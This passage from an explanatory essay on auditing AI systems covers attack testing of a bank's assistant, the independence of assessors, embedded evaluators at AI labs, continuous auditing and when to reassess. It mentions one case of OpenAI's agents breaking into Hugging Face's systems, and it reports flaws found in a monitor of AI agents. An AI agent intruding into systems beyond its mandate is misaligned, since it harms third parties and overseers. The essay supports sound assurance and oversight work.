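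For the bank's claim, black-box access to the model is less of a handicap than it seems, because the claim concerns outsiders who can only send messages, and the testers can see more than those outsiders can. However, attackers may develop an attack on a freely available model, where they can use gradients, and then try it on the bank's assistant. The testers can do the same, since trying the attack on the assistant requires only queries.

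The bank still can't inspect the supplier's training data or internal test results, or see whether the supplier has changed the model without notice. It can ask for a fixed version of the model, advance warning of updates, and a summary of the supplier's attack tests that gives the number of attempts and how much access the testers had. A small customer may get none of this. That is another reason to rely on the login check, because the bank's own auditors can read its code.

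### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

Access doesn't help much if the assessor has reasons to be lenient. The NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), written for the US Department of Commerce, compares self-assessment with outside evaluation. A company's own staff can see the relevant material, and their methods are currently more mature than those of outside evaluators. Industry groups warned that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. But people who evaluate their own work may be too forgiving, and other fields have found outside checks necessary. The NTIA concludes that both have value but self-assessment alone is unlikely to be enough.

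There are few agreed criteria for outside audits or auditors, so the NTIA considers it critical that auditors disclose their scope and methods. One organisation told the agency that auditors who could be liable for false assurance should keep as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions. This would protect the auditors, but it would also encourage them to check only that controls exist, unless one question was whether the system passed a specified attack test.

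The bank pays its certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to keep the bank happy. The choice of scope can do more damage than the fee, because even a scrupulous assessor would produce a reassuring report if the bank limited the work to the login check and left out the summaries of past conversations. If the bank can stop publication, its customers will see only the favourable reports.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer outside assessors a standard procedure with a table of responsibilities, interview questions for each group involved, a rubric that rates both the development process and its results, and a report template. They tried it on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the procedure suits different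 organisations and identifies problems specific to each system. But they ran both trials themselves, and the interviews gathered only experts' opinions of the procedure, so it is unclear how well other assessors could use it.

Kim and colleagues define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system, so the bank's own audit department might qualify. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) see advantages in such a department if it reports directly to the board, because insiders can have deeper and more continuous access than most outsiders. They accept that an in-house team may face more doubts about its independence.

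Assessors of the most advanced models depend heavily on the companies that develop them. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR in September 2026 that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and argued that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

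Evaluators can depend on a company without taking its money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, accepts no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators with employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. They had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but a model can do harm earlier, while the company uses it internally. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Many risks also depend on the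 company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't examine by querying the model.

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research worked at the company between 21 July and 11 August. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't disclose what it redacted.

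The later agreements are more open, but their terms vary widely. The details below come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
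|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and training data | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
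| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI can request redactions |

OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. A third assessor, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, compares this arrangement to contract work. METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover a single training run.

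OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to an NPR report reproduced in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI is correct about the standards, and the agreements do give both Apollo Research and Transluce the valuable right to say publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, so readers will at least know what the evaluators couldn't check. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

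Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to what the company promised than its arrangements with other evaluators do. Reuters reports that SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, also has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, according to NPR.

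The reports from OpenAI's November agreements have not come out yet, so it is too early to tell whether embedded evaluators will find more than outside ones did. Even with a thorough report on its supplier, the bank would still have to test its own assistant.

### How quickly evidence expires

METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the assessment, so even accurate findings could soon be out of date.

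Gomez and colleagues expect results about a model's behaviour to lose value fastest, because developers release new models and attackers invent new methods. They expect findings about access controls and logs to last longer, and findings about who has the authority to decide to last longest. These ratings are judgements, and there can be exceptions. For example, if only one manager can disable the bank's lookup function at night, the evidence about who has authority expires when that manager resigns.

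Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. A bank that accepted every release and tested once a year would spend most of the year using a model it had never attacked. Repeating all 2,995 attempts after each release would mean about 10,000 attempts a year, which is manageable if a program sends the messages. A newly published attack can also make the results outdated, even if the bank changes nothing.

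### A continuous audit, step by step

ETSI, a European standards body, has published a specification for repeating an assessment throughout a system's life, called TS 104 008. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes the method. The company first collects the requirements that apply to its system and turns them into metrics and thresholds that a program can check. For the bank, one metric could be the number of leaks in 500 automated attacks on a copy of the live assistant. Each cycle then has five steps:

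1. **Trigger.** A date in the calendar or an event, such as a model update or a change in the data, starts the cycle. The bank might run one every night and another after every update.
2. **Measurement.** Programs collect evidence such as logs and test results. The bank's program sends the 500 attacks and searches the replies for the invented customers' codes.
3. **Comparison.** The assessment program compares the result with the threshold. The bank sets its threshold at zero leaks.
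4. **Updated status.** The program records whether the system still meets each requirement, with a link to the evidence. After a leak, the assistant's status changes from "conforming" to "under review", and the named owner of that risk receives an alert.
5. **Correction.** Staff fix the problem, and the next cycle measures whether the fix worked. OpenAI said that it had repaired the flaws METR and Redwood found in its live safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the repairs. This step would require somebody to do so.

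The company can review the results itself or give an outside auditor direct access to the reports and evidence. A certifier can also use the current data, so that a certificate reflects how the system behaves now.

The nightly test is good at detecting a sudden deterioration. If an update raises the leak rate to 1 in 50, 500 attacks will almost certainly reveal it. The test is much worse at checking whether the assistant meets the bank's limit, since an assistant that leaks in exactly 1 attempt out of 1,000 gets through 61% of nights without a leak. Six clean nights make 3,000 attempts, but the bank can't count them all as independent if it sends the same 500 messages each night.

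### What the metrics leave out

An automated monitor detects only what its metrics cover. If a customer gets the assistant to confirm that a neighbour has missed a mortgage payment, a program that searches for codes records a pass because the reply contains none. A long series of passes may make the bank more confident than it was before it had a monitor.

Defenders of continuous auditing can reply that the bank should pair it with periodic red teaming. Red teamers can notice a kind of leak that nobody has defined, and the bank can turn each discovery into a new metric. The flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system support this reply, because a monitoring system is unlikely to reveal what it misses. Automated tests, in turn, cover the time between red-teaming exercises. No bank can afford to have experts attack its assistant every night, and a supplier may change the model the day after they leave.

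Pairing the two still leaves gaps. If the red team visits quarterly, an attack published the day after a visit could go untried for almost three months. A new metric may also catch the one message the red team used but miss a paraphrase. The first gap is easier to close, because the bank can start a new assessment in response to an event, such as a newly published attack, instead of waiting for the next scheduled visit.

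### When the bank should reassess its assistant

- **The supplier updates the model, or the bank changes its instructions or settings.** This voids the results of the 2,995 attempts. The review of the login check's source code still stands.
- **The bank gives the assistant a new tool or data source.** This voids the evidence that software outside the model limits access to accounts, and the attack results too, because nobody has attacked the new route.
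- **The bank changes the login system or the lookup function.** This voids the code review and the record of refused requests for other accounts.
- **Somebody publishes an attack that the testers didn't try.** This voids the argument that the tested attacks are at least as effective as those of real attackers.
- **A customer reports a leak that the monitoring program missed.** This voids the evidence that the bank detects leaks, and casts doubt on every clean result that the same program scored.
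- **The staff who can disable the lookup function change.** This voids the record of the night drill.
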